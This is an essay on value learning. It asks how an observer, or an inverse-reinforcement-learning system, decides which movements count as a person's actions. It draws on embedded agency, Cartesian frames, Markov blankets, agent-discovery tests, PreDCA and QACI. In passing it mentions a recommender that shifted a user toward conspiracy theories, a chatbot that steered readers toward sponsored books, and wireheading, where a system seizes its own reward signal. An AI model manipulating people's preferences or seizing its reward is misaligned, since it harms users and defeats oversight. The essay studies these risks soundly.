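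Another group knew in advance that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw "Sponsored" labels on them. In this group, 55.5 per cent chose a sponsored book, not significantly fewer than in the group without labels. A designer who counts a choice as a person's own only if that person had an informed chance to refuse would therefore accept the choices of the readers who saw labels and reject those of the readers who didn't, although the two groups chose sponsored books at similar rates.

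Counting a choice as a person's own only if they began it is probably too strict. *Beyond expert users* (2026) describes a study in which people imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI agent that asked about the sweater's features. Participants needed more explanation of some features before they could say what they wanted. A preference formed in this way may still be the shopper's own, just as it would be if a shop assistant had asked the questions.

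A chance to refuse is easier to build in. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) describes a shopping agent that must ask the shopper to confirm a purchase unless a second model finds enough support for it in the shopper's stated concern and the product information. But people may click "confirm" without thinking, just as they leave a pension default in place.

Endorsement is least reliable when influence has been most successful. Bob never asked for conspiracy theories and had no chance to refuse them, but he now endorses having seen them. Waiting before asking people what they endorse would help with effects that fade, as the charity donations did, but not with a lasting conversion.

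A designer could also ask which parts of the action the person decided, rather than judge the action as a whole. If Ana asks for something sweet and the agent buys the chocolate at the top of the page, Ana chose to buy something sweet, and the agent chose chocolate rather than dates. The designer can treat chocolate as the only option she had, so that the purchase doesn't change the estimate of how much she likes it. If she then returns the chocolate or asks for it again, that is new evidence of her taste. In the book experiment, a reader who turned down the dollar after learning about the sponsorship showed that the book was worth more than $1 to her, though not that she would have picked it without the chatbot.

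## Where does a person end and the environment begin?

To separate what Ana decided from what her AI agent decided, a designer has to know where Ana ends and her environment begins. The boundary seems easy to draw between Ana at her desk and an agent running in a data centre, but it is harder to draw inside her body. Her hand moves because muscles pull on it, the muscles pull because nerves fire, and the nerves fire because of earlier events in her brain. Our bodies are part of nature too, which complicates Davidson's claim that we only move our bodies and nature does the rest.

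Before inverse reinforcement learning can begin, someone must decide which parts of a system belong to the agent and which belong to its environment. An action is anything that crosses this agent-environment boundary from the agent's side.

### Agents inside the world

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call agents with a clean boundary "dualistic". Their example is Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so his actions are button presses. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she lives inside the world she is trying to change and has no well-defined channels for input and output. She is smaller than her environment, can think about and alter herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her.

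Standard models treat people like Alexei, but people are like Emmy, so it is unclear what a decision controls. If two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, we could say that each controls only its own movements, or that one decision moves both. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the answer depends on where we draw the boundary around the decision-maker.

It also becomes unclear what the options are. Alexei's options are the buttons on the controller, whereas Emmy will do only one thing, and which thing she does is a fact about her world. Suppose an agent knows that it will take a $10 note and leave a $5 note. If it uses ordinary conditional probability to predict the result of taking the $5, it has to divide zero by zero. An observer with a perfect physical model of Ana would have the same difficulty. The model would predict with certainty that she reaches for the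 chocolate, but it would not list the fruit as something she might have taken instead. The denominator of the Boltzmann formula sums over her options, so the observer has to describe Ana more coarsely, at a level where taking the fruit still counts as possible.

Demski and Garrabrant also ask how a machine could reliably identify humans in order to learn what they want. They warn that merely decent object recognition could lead back to wireheading, in which a system seizes control of its reward signal instead of doing what people intended.

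### A hand that slips

Suppose Ravi always means to take cup A, but he has a tremor and his hand lands on cup B one time in five. An observer who puts the boundary at his hand counts taking a cup as the action. Ravi takes A 80 per cent of the time, so with β at 1 the observer infers that he values A more than B by ln 4, or about 1.39.

Another observer puts the boundary at Ravi's intention and counts meaning to take a cup as the action. The nerves and muscles in his arm then belong to the environment, and the slips belong in the transition function. Suppose he would slip just as often if he meant to take B, and knows it. If he values A more than B by Δ, then meaning to take A has an expected reward 0.6Δ higher than meaning to take B, because it gets him A 80 per cent of the time rather than 20. The Boltzmann formula gives

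P(means to take A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6Δ))

Ravi means to take A every time, and the probability of this rises towards 1 as Δ grows. Ten such choices favour a Δ of 5 over one of 1.39 by about 23 to 1, and a Δ of 10 over one of 5 by about 1.6 to 1. Only the observer's prior, P(R), can set an upper limit on Δ, because Ravi's choices always favour a larger value.

A camera doesn't record intentions, so in practice this observer would see only which cup Ravi took and would have to assume how often he slips. The inferred preference is very sensitive to that assumption.

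| Assumed rate of slips | How often Ravi meant to take A | Inferred preference for A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 87.5% | 2.43 |
| 15% | 92.9% | 3.66 |
| 20% | 100% | No upper limit |

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) examines a similar problem in ordinary reinforcement learning. Programs that play video games often shrink each screen image before deciding what to do. The program behaves the same way whether we treat the shrinking as part of the program or as part of the game, but the optimal values, the Q in the Boltzmann formula, generally differ.

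The average reward that a fixed policy earns doesn't depend on the boundary, because we can measure it by running the policy and averaging the scores. If A is worth 1 to Ravi and B is worth 0, he averages 0.8 wherever we draw the boundary. But the boundary does change the best he could have done. If it is at his hand, he could have averaged 1, so he falls short by 0.2. If it is at his intention, the best possible average is 0.8, so he is choosing perfectly. IRL is sensitive to the boundary because it interprets what people do by comparing it with the best they could have done.

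Jiang also proves that an expert's demonstrations can be useless to a learner with a different boundary. Suppose two roads each end at a junction where only one turn leads home. Turning left is correct 90 per cent of the time on the first road and 50 per cent of the time on the second. A driver who can read the signs at the junction will get home by either road, so she has no reason to prefer the first. A learner that can't read the signs should take the first road and turn left, but it can't discover this from her choice of road, even if she drives perfectly.

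### What a thermostat wants

The AI alignment researcher Charlie Steiner argues that no single boundary is the right one. He says that extracting values from a person always depends on choices such as "which atoms exactly count as part of the person", and what to do when the person says different things at different times. Different choices can lead to very different values, and he denies that a person has one set of true values for the right choice to reveal.

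His main example is a simple thermostat that turns on the furnace whenever its sensor is colder than the set temperature. We might say that it wants the house to be at that temperature. If somebody blocks the vents to the upper floor, though, it does nothing to unblock them, and now seems to want only the lower floor to be warm. The description "it wants to send a signal when one voltage is lower than another" covers both cases, but there the word "wants" adds nothing, and we might as well describe the circuit.

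Steiner thinks people are similar. In the environment of his distant ancestors, he would act like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. If we added crisps, he would act like someone who wants tasty food. If we injected him with heroin, he would act like someone who wants more heroin, and anatomy and chemistry would predict this better than his tastes. Each description covers more situations than the one before but treats him less like an agent.

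One reader replied that Steiner had shown only that good descriptions of people's values are hard to infer, not that none exist. This is logically correct, but we need a standard for calling one description better than another. That standard can't be predictive accuracy alone, because the most accurate description of the thermostat includes no wants.

Another reader argued that assuming capable people want things is an efficient way to predict what they will achieve. If we assume that the chess champion Garry Kasparov wants to win, we can predict that he will beat a randomly chosen opponent, even if we can't predict any of his moves. This is a good reason to say that he wants to win, but it doesn't help much with the boundary, because he wants to win wherever we draw the line in his arm. A third reader objected that people, unlike thermostats, can examine their own desires. Steiner mostly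 agreed, but replied that introspection is better at producing talk about wants than at producing a function that scores states of the world.

### Is one frame as good as another?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the argument from values to agency. They start with a standard definition: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that we must make a commitment of our own before we can apply each of these conditions, and that the four commitments together make up a reference frame.

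The most familiar difficulty is where to draw the boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we might count as part of the person or the surroundings, depending on what they are doing with it. Another difficulty is deciding whether a system originates what it does. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it doesn't seem to originate its fall, but the answer depends on which causes we include in our model, as the designers of algorithms that search for agents acknowledge.

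The goal is just as flexible, since we could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so. A rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if we look only at the rule itself, which never changes.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but their argument shows only that we have to make them. They leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and mention predictive and explanatory power as possibilities. In Ravi's case, prediction does favour one boundary. Suppose he puts on a brace that stops the tremor. If he took A 80 per cent of the time because he mildly preferred it, he will go on taking it at about that rate. If he strongly preferred A but his hand was unsteady, he will now take it almost every time. Twenty cups of A in a row would favour the boundary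 at his intention by about 87 to 1. An observer could keep the boundary at his hand by supposing that the brace makes him choose more reliably, but the unreliability it removed would still be the tremor.

Where we draw the boundary sometimes makes no difference. If the nerves below Ravi's elbow work perfectly, putting the boundary at his elbow or at his wrist gives the same predictions and the same inferred values. The choice is hard when two frames predict the same behaviour but imply different values. We could treat Ana's habit of reaching into the bowl as part of Ana, and infer that she likes chocolate more when she is distracted. Or we could treat it as part of her environment, like Ravi's tremor, so that it pushes her hand towards the chocolate while she is thinking about her call. Both accounts can predict 8 chocolates in 10 during calls and fewer when she pays attention.

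An experiment might show that the habit works separately from Ana's deliberate choices, but it couldn't show whether the habit is part of her. Some answers are still more reasonable than others. For example, it would be reasonable to consider whether Ana wants to be rid of the habit, as Ravi presumably wants to be rid of his tremor. But giving weight to that wish is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.

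### Comparing boundaries side by side

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, offer a notation for describing the same situation with different boundaries. A Cartesian frame has a set of acts A, a set of environment states E, and a rule that says which possible world, a · e, results when the agent does *a* and the environment is in state *e*. We can write it as a table. This is Ravi's, with the boundary at his intention:

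| | Hand steady | Hand slips |
|---|---|---|
| Means to take A | Gets A | Gets B |
| Means to take B | Gets B | Gets A |

With the boundary at Ravi's hand, the table has only one column. Taking A gets him A, and taking B gets him B. The possible worlds are the same in both tables, but he can guarantee getting A only in the second.

The framework treats two acts as the same if they lead to the same world in every state of the environment. Whether they do depends on which differences between worlds matter, and the designer has to decide that. Taking a red bus and taking a blue bus are one act if we record only whether commuters get to work, but two if we also record the colour of the bus. Treating equivalent acts as one deals with exact duplicates in the red bus/blue bus problem, but not with near-copies.

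Cartesian frames can also describe agents within agents. A sales department is a subagent of its company. A person who has made a commitment has fewer options than before and is a subagent of their earlier self. If Ana throws out her chocolate on Sunday night, Monday's Ana can choose only among the options that Sunday's Ana left her.

The mathematics gives no reason to prefer any one of these frames. We can even swap the rows and columns of Ravi's table and get another valid Cartesian frame, in which the steadiness of his hand is the agent's choice and his intention is part of the environment. The notation shows what each boundary implies about a person's options, but each frame requires a clean separation between agent and environment, which Emmy lacks.

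### Markov blankets

Another approach is to look for the boundary in the statistics of the system. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables and the dependencies between them. A variable's Markov blanket is a set of other variables whose values, once known, leave nothing more to learn about it from the rest of the network. In a network where arrows run from causes to effects, the blanket contains the variable's direct causes, its direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects.

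The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues use Markov blankets to mark the boundary between an organism and its environment. They divide the blanket into sensory states, through which the environment affects the organism, and active states, through which the organism affects the environment. If this worked for people, an observer could identify a person's actions by finding their active states.

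Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object that this mistakes a feature of a model for a feature of the world. One example is the knee-jerk reflex. Neurons in the spine make the leg kick, and they can fire in response to a command from the patient's brain or a tap on the knee from a doctor's hammer. The hammer is another direct cause of the neurons' firing, so it belongs to the blanket around the brain's command.

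A small calculation shows why the blanket has to include the hammer. Suppose the command and the tap each occur one time in ten, independently, and either is enough to make the neurons fire. If we know only that the neurons fired, the probability that the brain sent the command is 53 per cent. If we then learn that the doctor tapped the knee, it falls back to 10 per cent. The tap therefore carries information about the command that the firing alone does not. But nobody would say that a doctor's hammer is part of the patient's boundary or one of the patient's actions.

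We could start with the spinal neurons instead of the command, but then the blanket would include anyone else who might move the patient's leg. In both cases, we have to decide what is inside before we can find the blanket. The result also depends on how detailed the model is. The hammer hits a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine, so a more detailed model would put something else next to the neurons. Bruineberg and colleagues see no obvious place to stop, since there is always a closer cause.

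The same calculation could help with the pilot who hit his attacker. An observer who knew how often blows like his come from reflexes and how often from commands could estimate the probability that he meant it. But the observer would already be treating the command as the pilot's and the reflex as something that happened to him, and neither judgement comes from the blanket.

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2021) drew 35 published commentaries. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree that drawing conclusions about the world from a modelling tool is dangerous, but see a continuum between the two uses rather than a sharp divide. A continuum seems reasonable, because a boundary that kept appearing in many good models of an organism would probably correspond to something real. Another commentary, *There is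 no “inference within a model”*, argues that blankets of either kind are the wrong tool for settling whether the mind extends beyond the head.

### Notebooks, waiters and AI models

Clark and Chalmers argue in *The Extended Mind* that a person's mind can extend into the environment. In their example, Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries, and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she searched her memory. They reason that something is a belief because of the role it plays, and that it can play that role outside the body.

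Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case convincing. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he automatically endorses what he reads, and the information is there because he consciously endorsed it in the past. They are less sure that the last feature is necessary, because people may acquire beliefs without ever considering them.

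If Otto had written down 51st Street by mistake, he would have gone there instead. An observer who had read the notebook would still infer that he wanted to see the exhibition, whether the notebook was part of Otto or of his surroundings. The boundary matters more when a preference is stored outside the person. Clark and Chalmers suggest that a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals might be a case of extended desire. If the waiter brings lamb when the customer asks for "the usual", an observer who counts the waiter as part of the customer's mind will credit the customer with choosing lamb, while one who doesn't will conclude only that the customer was happy to leave the choice to the waiter.

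In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa mock the extended mind theory with a riddle in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. They object that interacting closely with a thinker doesn't make a thing part of the thinking. *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* defends the theory against this objection. Clark and Chalmers reply to such doubts by asking what important difference there is between Otto and Inga, other than where they keep the address. This reply is strong in Otto's case because he wrote the notebook, but it is weaker for an object that has tendencies of its own.

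AI models bring their own preferences when people use them. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that building "hybrid thinking systems" from biological and non-biological parts is basic human nature, and that this should change how we think about the threats and promises of AI. If Ana and her shopping agent form one such system, it prefers chocolate to fruit, although Ana considered alone prefers fruit.

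The four features suggest a way to separate the person from the environment. Suppose Ana uses the agent for all her shopping and accepts whatever it buys. A note she wrote in its memory, "dark chocolate, no nuts", has all four features. The agent's general leaning towards chocolate has only the first three, because it came from training and she has never considered it. Even if the fourth feature is optional for beliefs, it seems important for values. If it weren't required, the less Ana questioned her agent, the more of its training an observer would count as her own taste.

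People may not notice when somebody changes information they have stored. New Scientist describes a 2019 study at the University of Waterloo in which volunteers typed out a list of words to help them remember it. When a word that didn't belong appeared in the list, they were highly confident that it had been there all along. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe something that another person had slipped into his notebook, but leave the question open. They also suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If a company quietly edited Ana's note to say "milk chocolate", she might accept the change and even remember it as her own choice. An observer would need the history of the note, not just its contents, to tell whose preference it recorded.

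## Can a formal rule pick out a person's actions in a physical world?

An observer had to know already which parts of the world were Ravi and Ana to say that Ravi's tremor belonged to his surroundings, or that Ana wrote the note in her agent's memory. A machine with only a physical description of the world would have unlabelled particles and forces. Several researchers have tried to write rules that would find the agents in such a description, along with what those agents do and want. Some rules start from a system's known inputs and outputs, some from a list of variables, and the most ambitious from physics alone.

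### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can often predict a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, which he called taking the intentional stance. We predict other systems better by treating them as mechanisms. In 2018, Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg turned this distinction into a test. They describe a device by listing how it responds to each input, and an agent by stating the goal it pursues. An observer then uses Bayes' rule to judge which kind of description better explains the behaviour.

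Suppose an object on a board of 64 squares always moves towards a lamp, and we have watched it in 20 positions. To describe it as a device, we specify one of four moves for each position, which takes 40 bits. To describe it as an agent, we name only the square with the lamp, which takes 6 bits. If each extra bit halves a description's prior probability, and both descriptions predict every move, the agent description is 2³⁴, or about 17 billion, times as probable as the device description. If we had watched only one move, the device description would take 2 bits and would be 16 times as probable as the agent description.

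Orseau and colleagues tried their test on the paths of an object in a toy grid world. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to it. When a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already so short that assuming a goal could not shorten it. The test is also based only on what the system does, so a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe might pass as an agent that wants to stop the water.

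In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that any deterministic behaviour is the uniquely best behaviour for some combination of goal and surroundings. It is enough to suppose that the system believes doing anything else would make success impossible. Armstrong and Mindermann's flawless chooser, whose every action is exactly what the chooser wants to do at that moment, is much the same construction. So finding a goal that the behaviour serves perfectly doesn't show that a system is an agent, and a test like Orseau's has to rely on its preference for simple goals.

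Random behaviour, by contrast, usually can't be the only best policy for a goal. If Ana really chooses at random, taking chocolate 8 times in 10, then whenever that policy is best for a goal, always taking chocolate is just as good. The exceptions are agents with limits, such as a poor memory, who can do better with a random policy than with any fixed one.

McGregor and colleagues regard the intentional stance as optional and accept that several attributions of goals and beliefs may fit one system. They concede that they can't yet use their framework to determine which attribution is more natural. They study the framework's mathematical properties and do not try to compute examples.

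Both approaches start with a system whose inputs and outputs somebody has already listed. They could help decide whether Ana is an agent, but not whether a twitch is one of her outputs. Looking inside the system doesn't necessarily help. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, define when we can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs and decisions about a partly hidden world. On their definition, even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as influencing that world, through "actions" that exist only in the interpretation.

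### Changing what an action does

Kenton and colleagues propose an experimental test. They define an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects on the world. The rock isn't an agent because it would stay the same size if somebody widened the pipe.

The test starts with a list of variables. Each has a mechanism, which determines how it depends on the variables that cause it. The experimenter changes one mechanism, gives the system time to learn about the change, and checks whether any other mechanism changes in response. In the paper's simplest example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares, one of which contains cheese:

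mouse's choice → mouse's position → whether it gets the cheese

The mouse ends up on the side it chose 75 per cent of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. The mouse's chances of getting it are

choosing right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

choosing left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

If the experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will head left. It will also head left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse ends up on the opposite side from the one it heads for three times in four. The mouse's choice therefore depends on both the ice and the cheese, but moving the cheese doesn't change how slippery the ice is.

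Another experiment shows which of these the mouse cares about for its own sake. If the mouse has the same chance of getting cheese wherever it stands, it stops adjusting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. If its choice no longer affects where it goes, it stops adjusting to the cheese as well. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the choice is a decision and the cheese is its goal. They turn these steps into an algorithm and prove that, under certain assumptions, it finds every decision and goal in the graph.

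The same test gives a reasonable answer about the pilot who hit his attacker. Suppose we made hitting an attacker bring down the plane, and made sure the pilot knew it. If his arm would still fly out, the blow was not a decision. That conclusion agrees with Anscombe and Davidson, but reaching it doesn't require asking the pilot for his reasons.

Whether Ana's habitual reach counts as a decision depends on how long the experimenter waits. If a colleague swaps the chocolate and the fruit in her bowl, her hand may go to the old place during the next call, as though the reach were a reflex. After a month she will probably have learned the new arrangement. Kenton and colleagues measure behaviour after learning has finished, so they would probably count the reach as a decision.

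The answer also depends on whether the observer treats the process that created a system as part of it. A thermostat doesn't adapt if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, so on its own it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as one. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction between a trained AI model that no longer learns and the training that produced it. By this reasoning, the pilot's reflex could count as a decision after all if we included the evolution of human reflexes.

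### The variables come first

The algorithm identifies which of the variables a researcher gives it are decisions. In Kenton and colleagues' example, the variables are a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer somebody builds from it, and whether its reading is correct.

| Variables in the graph | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
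| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

All three answers make sense, but they differ on whether the thermometer is a decision, a goal or neither. Similarly, Ravi's intention is the decision if the graph contains his intention, his hand and the cup he gets, but if the graph leaves out the intention, the decision is what his hand does. This is the frame-dependence that Abel and colleagues described. The algorithm could supply the list of actions that IRL needs, but only after somebody had decided how much of what happens inside Ravi the graph should include.

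Kenton and colleagues advise researchers to include only variables they know how to measure and change. This would favour Ravi's hand over his intention, since nobody knows how to set a person's intention without changing anything else about them. But that is a limit of our instruments, and it seems a poor reason to conclude that his tremor expresses what he wants.

The proof also assumes that agents always choose the best option available, and that the experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way they like. That much control is feasible in a computer simulation. With people, we could test small choices like Ana's, but we could not rearrange the consequences of getting married and wait for people to adapt. We could describe a change to them and ask what they would do, but that would bring back the problems with stated preferences.

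Another limitation matters particularly for machines that learn what people want. In an assistance game, a robot watches a person to learn their preferences and then tries to satisfy them, so the two share a goal. Kenton and colleagues show that their algorithm attributes all the decisions in such a game to a single agent. The better Ana's shopping agent served her, the harder it would be for this method to separate its purchases from hers. Kenton and colleagues worked through all these examples on paper, without running the algorithm, and suggest that it would be easiest to use in software simulations.

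### What a structure would be for

A purely physical description of the world has no variables like "hand" and "cup". *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses a cellular automaton as a simple substitute for physics. A cellular automaton is a set of cells, each with one of a few possible values, and a fixed rule updates them all at each step. Nothing in it is labelled as an agent. A structure, written *str*, is any pattern of values on any finite set of cells.

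Oesterheld treats a structure as if somebody had chosen it for a purpose, and uses Bayes' theorem to infer the purpose:

P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) × P(u) / P(str@i)

str@i means that the structure exists at time step *i*, and *u* is a utility function that assigns a number to each possible history of the world. P(str@i | u) is the probability that a roughly rational designer who wanted to maximise *u* would have put this structure there. P(u) is the plausibility of *u* as a goal before we look at the structure, and Oesterheld suggests making it higher for goals with shorter descriptions.

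For example, suppose 1,000 structures could fill a small patch of cells, and the one we find keeps a neighbouring cell lit. Only 2 of the 1,000 do this, so a designer who wanted the cell lit would have picked this one with probability 1/2. The structure also makes its surroundings more disordered, but 800 of the 1,000 do that, so a designer who wanted disorder would have picked it with probability 1/800. We are therefore 400 times as likely to find this structure if the designer wanted a lit cell as if the designer wanted disorder. But if the lit-cell goal takes 10 more bits to describe, and each extra bit halves the prior probability, then disorder is 1,024 times as probable before we see the structure. After we see it, disorder is still the more probable goal, by about 2.6 to 1.

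This rule doesn't require a list of actions. Ana's arm is evidence of her goals because it is good for reaching things, whether or not she moves it. The pilot's reflex is a feature that a designer would include for some purposes and not others, so nobody has to decide whether his blow was an action.

However, what a body is good for may differ from what the person wants. Ana's body stores fat efficiently, and a designer who wanted her to survive a famine would have chosen it for that reason. Her appetite for chocolate may serve the same purpose. Oesterheld knowingly equates intention with purpose, because a purely physical world contains only the structure and no separate "true intention" to discover. But the rule could attribute to Ana the goals that her ancestors' bodies seem to have evolved to serve, and ignore what she told her doctor.

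Oesterheld avoids drawing a boundary around each person by counting every possible structure. A structure's welfare is the average of all utility functions, weighted by their probabilities, and the total adds up the welfare of every structure at every time step. But Ana, Ana without her left hand and Ana together with her chair are three different structures, and the total includes all three. If ten nearby cells make no difference to anything, we can include or omit them in 1,024 ways, so the same wish could count 1,024 times. This resembles the red bus/blue bus problem, with near-copies of people instead of buses. Oesterheld hopes that meaningless structures will mostly receive utility functions that are indifferent to everything, but this wouldn't remove the duplicates of Ana.

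The rule also requires somebody to supply a prior over goals and a standard of rational design. Oesterheld acknowledges that the prior is subjective and that philosophers disagree about what a rational designer would choose. The standard is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann said observation can't provide. The rule remains only a definition, because nobody could calculate a sum over every structure and every utility function, even for a small automaton.

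### Finding whoever could have stopped the AI

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), a procedure for an AI to find the person it should help. PreDCA also starts from physics, but its basic units are programs rather than patterns of cells. On this view, a person is a program that runs on a brain, and the person's actions are the program's outputs.

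Soto (2022), in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled*, gives a non-mathematical explanation in which the AI first works out which programs the universe is running by considering what would happen if a program had a different output. If a robot would move left when a program outputs 0 and right when it outputs 1, the program is running somewhere. Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, gives the example of 7 × 9. If the universe would be the same whatever the answer was, nobody has worked it out or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

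The AI then looks for programs that are agents. For each program, it searches for a utility function that the program's behaviour serves well, penalising more complex functions. In Soto's example, Alice takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a large basket. A wish for those four things in that order fits perfectly, but a wish for red things is simpler. The AI then rates the program's intelligence by how few other ways of behaving would have served that utility function better.

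Next, the AI identifies its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing. These include the person who switched it on, a cat that could have chewed through the power cable, and perhaps distant aliens who could have invaded long ago. The AI could narrow these down by using a rough scientific model of a human and favouring agents whose actions affect it very quickly, since they are probably close by. Finally, it infers the chosen person's utility function from what they did before the AI existed. It therefore gains nothing by changing their preferences, unlike the recommender that made Bob believe conspiracy theories. But it would also ignore Ana's change of mind if she gave up chocolate a year after switching on her assistant.

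Soto says the most important requirement is that these definitions give sensible answers in messy real situations. One such situation is deciding which parts of Ana's body count as Ana. If her brain runs a program, so does her brain together with her spinal cord, and a knee-jerk is an output of the larger program but something that happens to the smaller one. Both programs are running, and Ana could have stopped the AI whichever one we call Ana, so the choice between them would have to come from the measures of simplicity and intelligence. Nobody designed those measures to decide whether a spinal cord is part of the person.

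The penalty for complexity may also be too weak. The goal "Do exactly what this brain would do" takes many bits to write down because it includes a copy of the brain, but its length is fixed. Suppose it takes K bits more than a sensible account of Ana's values, but that account predicts her actions slightly less well and so needs an extra tenth of a bit to encode each one. After more than 10 × K actions, the copy of the brain gives the shorter total description. Whether a person performs that many actions in a lifetime depends partly on whether we count purchases or muscle movements.

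### A theory in which more is never worse

PreDCA relies on a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism. In the theory's original version, every agent that it could describe had to regard a universe that runs more programs as at least as good as one that runs fewer, a requirement known as the monotonicity principle. The destruction of everything would therefore always be the worst possible outcome, and an agent that cared only about its own experiences would have to consider death worse than any torture. Many people disagree, so the theory could not represent their values.

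The problem came from the bridge transform, the function that turns beliefs about physics and mathematics into beliefs about which programs are running. The original version never ruled out that every program was running. Agents in this theory plan for the worst possibility they consider, so an agent that objected to some program would have to plan as if that program were running, whatever the evidence.

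Ogren's post presents a new bridge transform, with mathematics by Kosoy. Roughly, it starts from the possibilities in which the universe runs no more programs than it has to. An agent can then conclude that a program isn't running, and it can object to programs that are. The new transform also behaves oddly when an agent starts out knowing nothing about how physics and computation are related, because it makes the agent confident that they are unrelated.

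This work removes an objection to the theory, but it doesn't bring PreDCA close to use. Ogren calls the lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining gap. Without one, nobody can prove how well such an agent would perform while it was still learning about the world, which would be essential for showing that it was safe. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy lists Physicalist Superimitation, another protocol that uses the same theory, as a candidate for aligning AI, and describes a programme of mathematical research that would have to come first.

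### Choosing the channel by hand

A designer could avoid the search by specifying where a person's actions appear. In 2012, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining a person by a record of their inputs and outputs, such as what they see on a screen and what they type. A mathematical model that reproduces the record can stand in for the person, and we can define what they want as what the model would eventually type if it had a very long time to think. It doesn't matter whether the model includes the person's chair or leaves out their legs, as long as it produces the right text.

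*an evangelion dialogue explaining the qaci alignment plan* uses characters from a Japanese animated series to explain Tamsin Leake's proposal, question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI). The proposal uses two computer files. A person receives a question in one file and, after an interval, leaves an answer in the other. An AI would find both files in its model of the physical world and work out what the second would have contained if the first had held a different question. Everything that happens between the question and the answer, including the person's thinking, reading and eating, is part of the process that produces the answer.

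Like PreDCA, both proposals are definitions rather than working systems, but their treatment of actions is much easier to understand. An action is whatever arrives through the channel, so a reflex counts if it hits a key but not if it knocks over a cup. If a colleague types half the answer, that counts too. A designer can deal with many of these cases by locking the door and letting the person correct their mistakes, but there is no similar fix for the boundary between a brain and a spinal cord.

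However, the channel carries only what the person chooses to write. It would include what Ana told her doctor, but not what she takes from the bowl unless she mentioned it. The designer also needs a way to predict her answers to questions she was never asked, and many models could match every answer on record yet predict different answers to the next question.

A file might exist as charges in a memory chip, as light on a screen and as a backup in another building. An AI that works from physics needs a rule for choosing among these. If it changed the question only in a backup that Ana never opened, it would conclude that her answer did not depend on the question.

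## How should a designer choose what to count?

No formal rule can yet identify a person's actions on its own, so designers have to choose what to count. They could give a machine a task so narrow that its controls determine what counts as an action, or combine many kinds of evidence. They could also let people decide how a machine should interpret their behaviour, or stop treating preferences as the target.

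### Let the interface decide

When an expert teaches a car to park, a designer can count the signals to the steering wheel and brake as the actions without a theory of action. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises most uses of reward functions but accepts narrow ones like this. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they usually know how to weigh quality against cost, so a single number for each option can represent what they want. Limiting what the system can do also limits the damage from a badly learned reward function.

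However, a reward function learned in one setting is unlikely to apply in another. A designer could learn one for each setting and let users switch between them, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe this as solving several narrow problems and stitching the answers together.

A shopping assistant that counts only what Ana puts in her basket would infer that she prefers fruit by 1.39, which is good enough for next week's order. An assistant that stocks her bowl needs its own controls. If Ana requests snacks with a button beside the bowl, she will probably press it for chocolate while she is on the phone. If she fills in a form on Sunday evening, she will probably tick fruit. Both interfaces show clearly what she did, but by choosing one, the designer has already decided which of her tendencies to serve.

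### Combine the evidence

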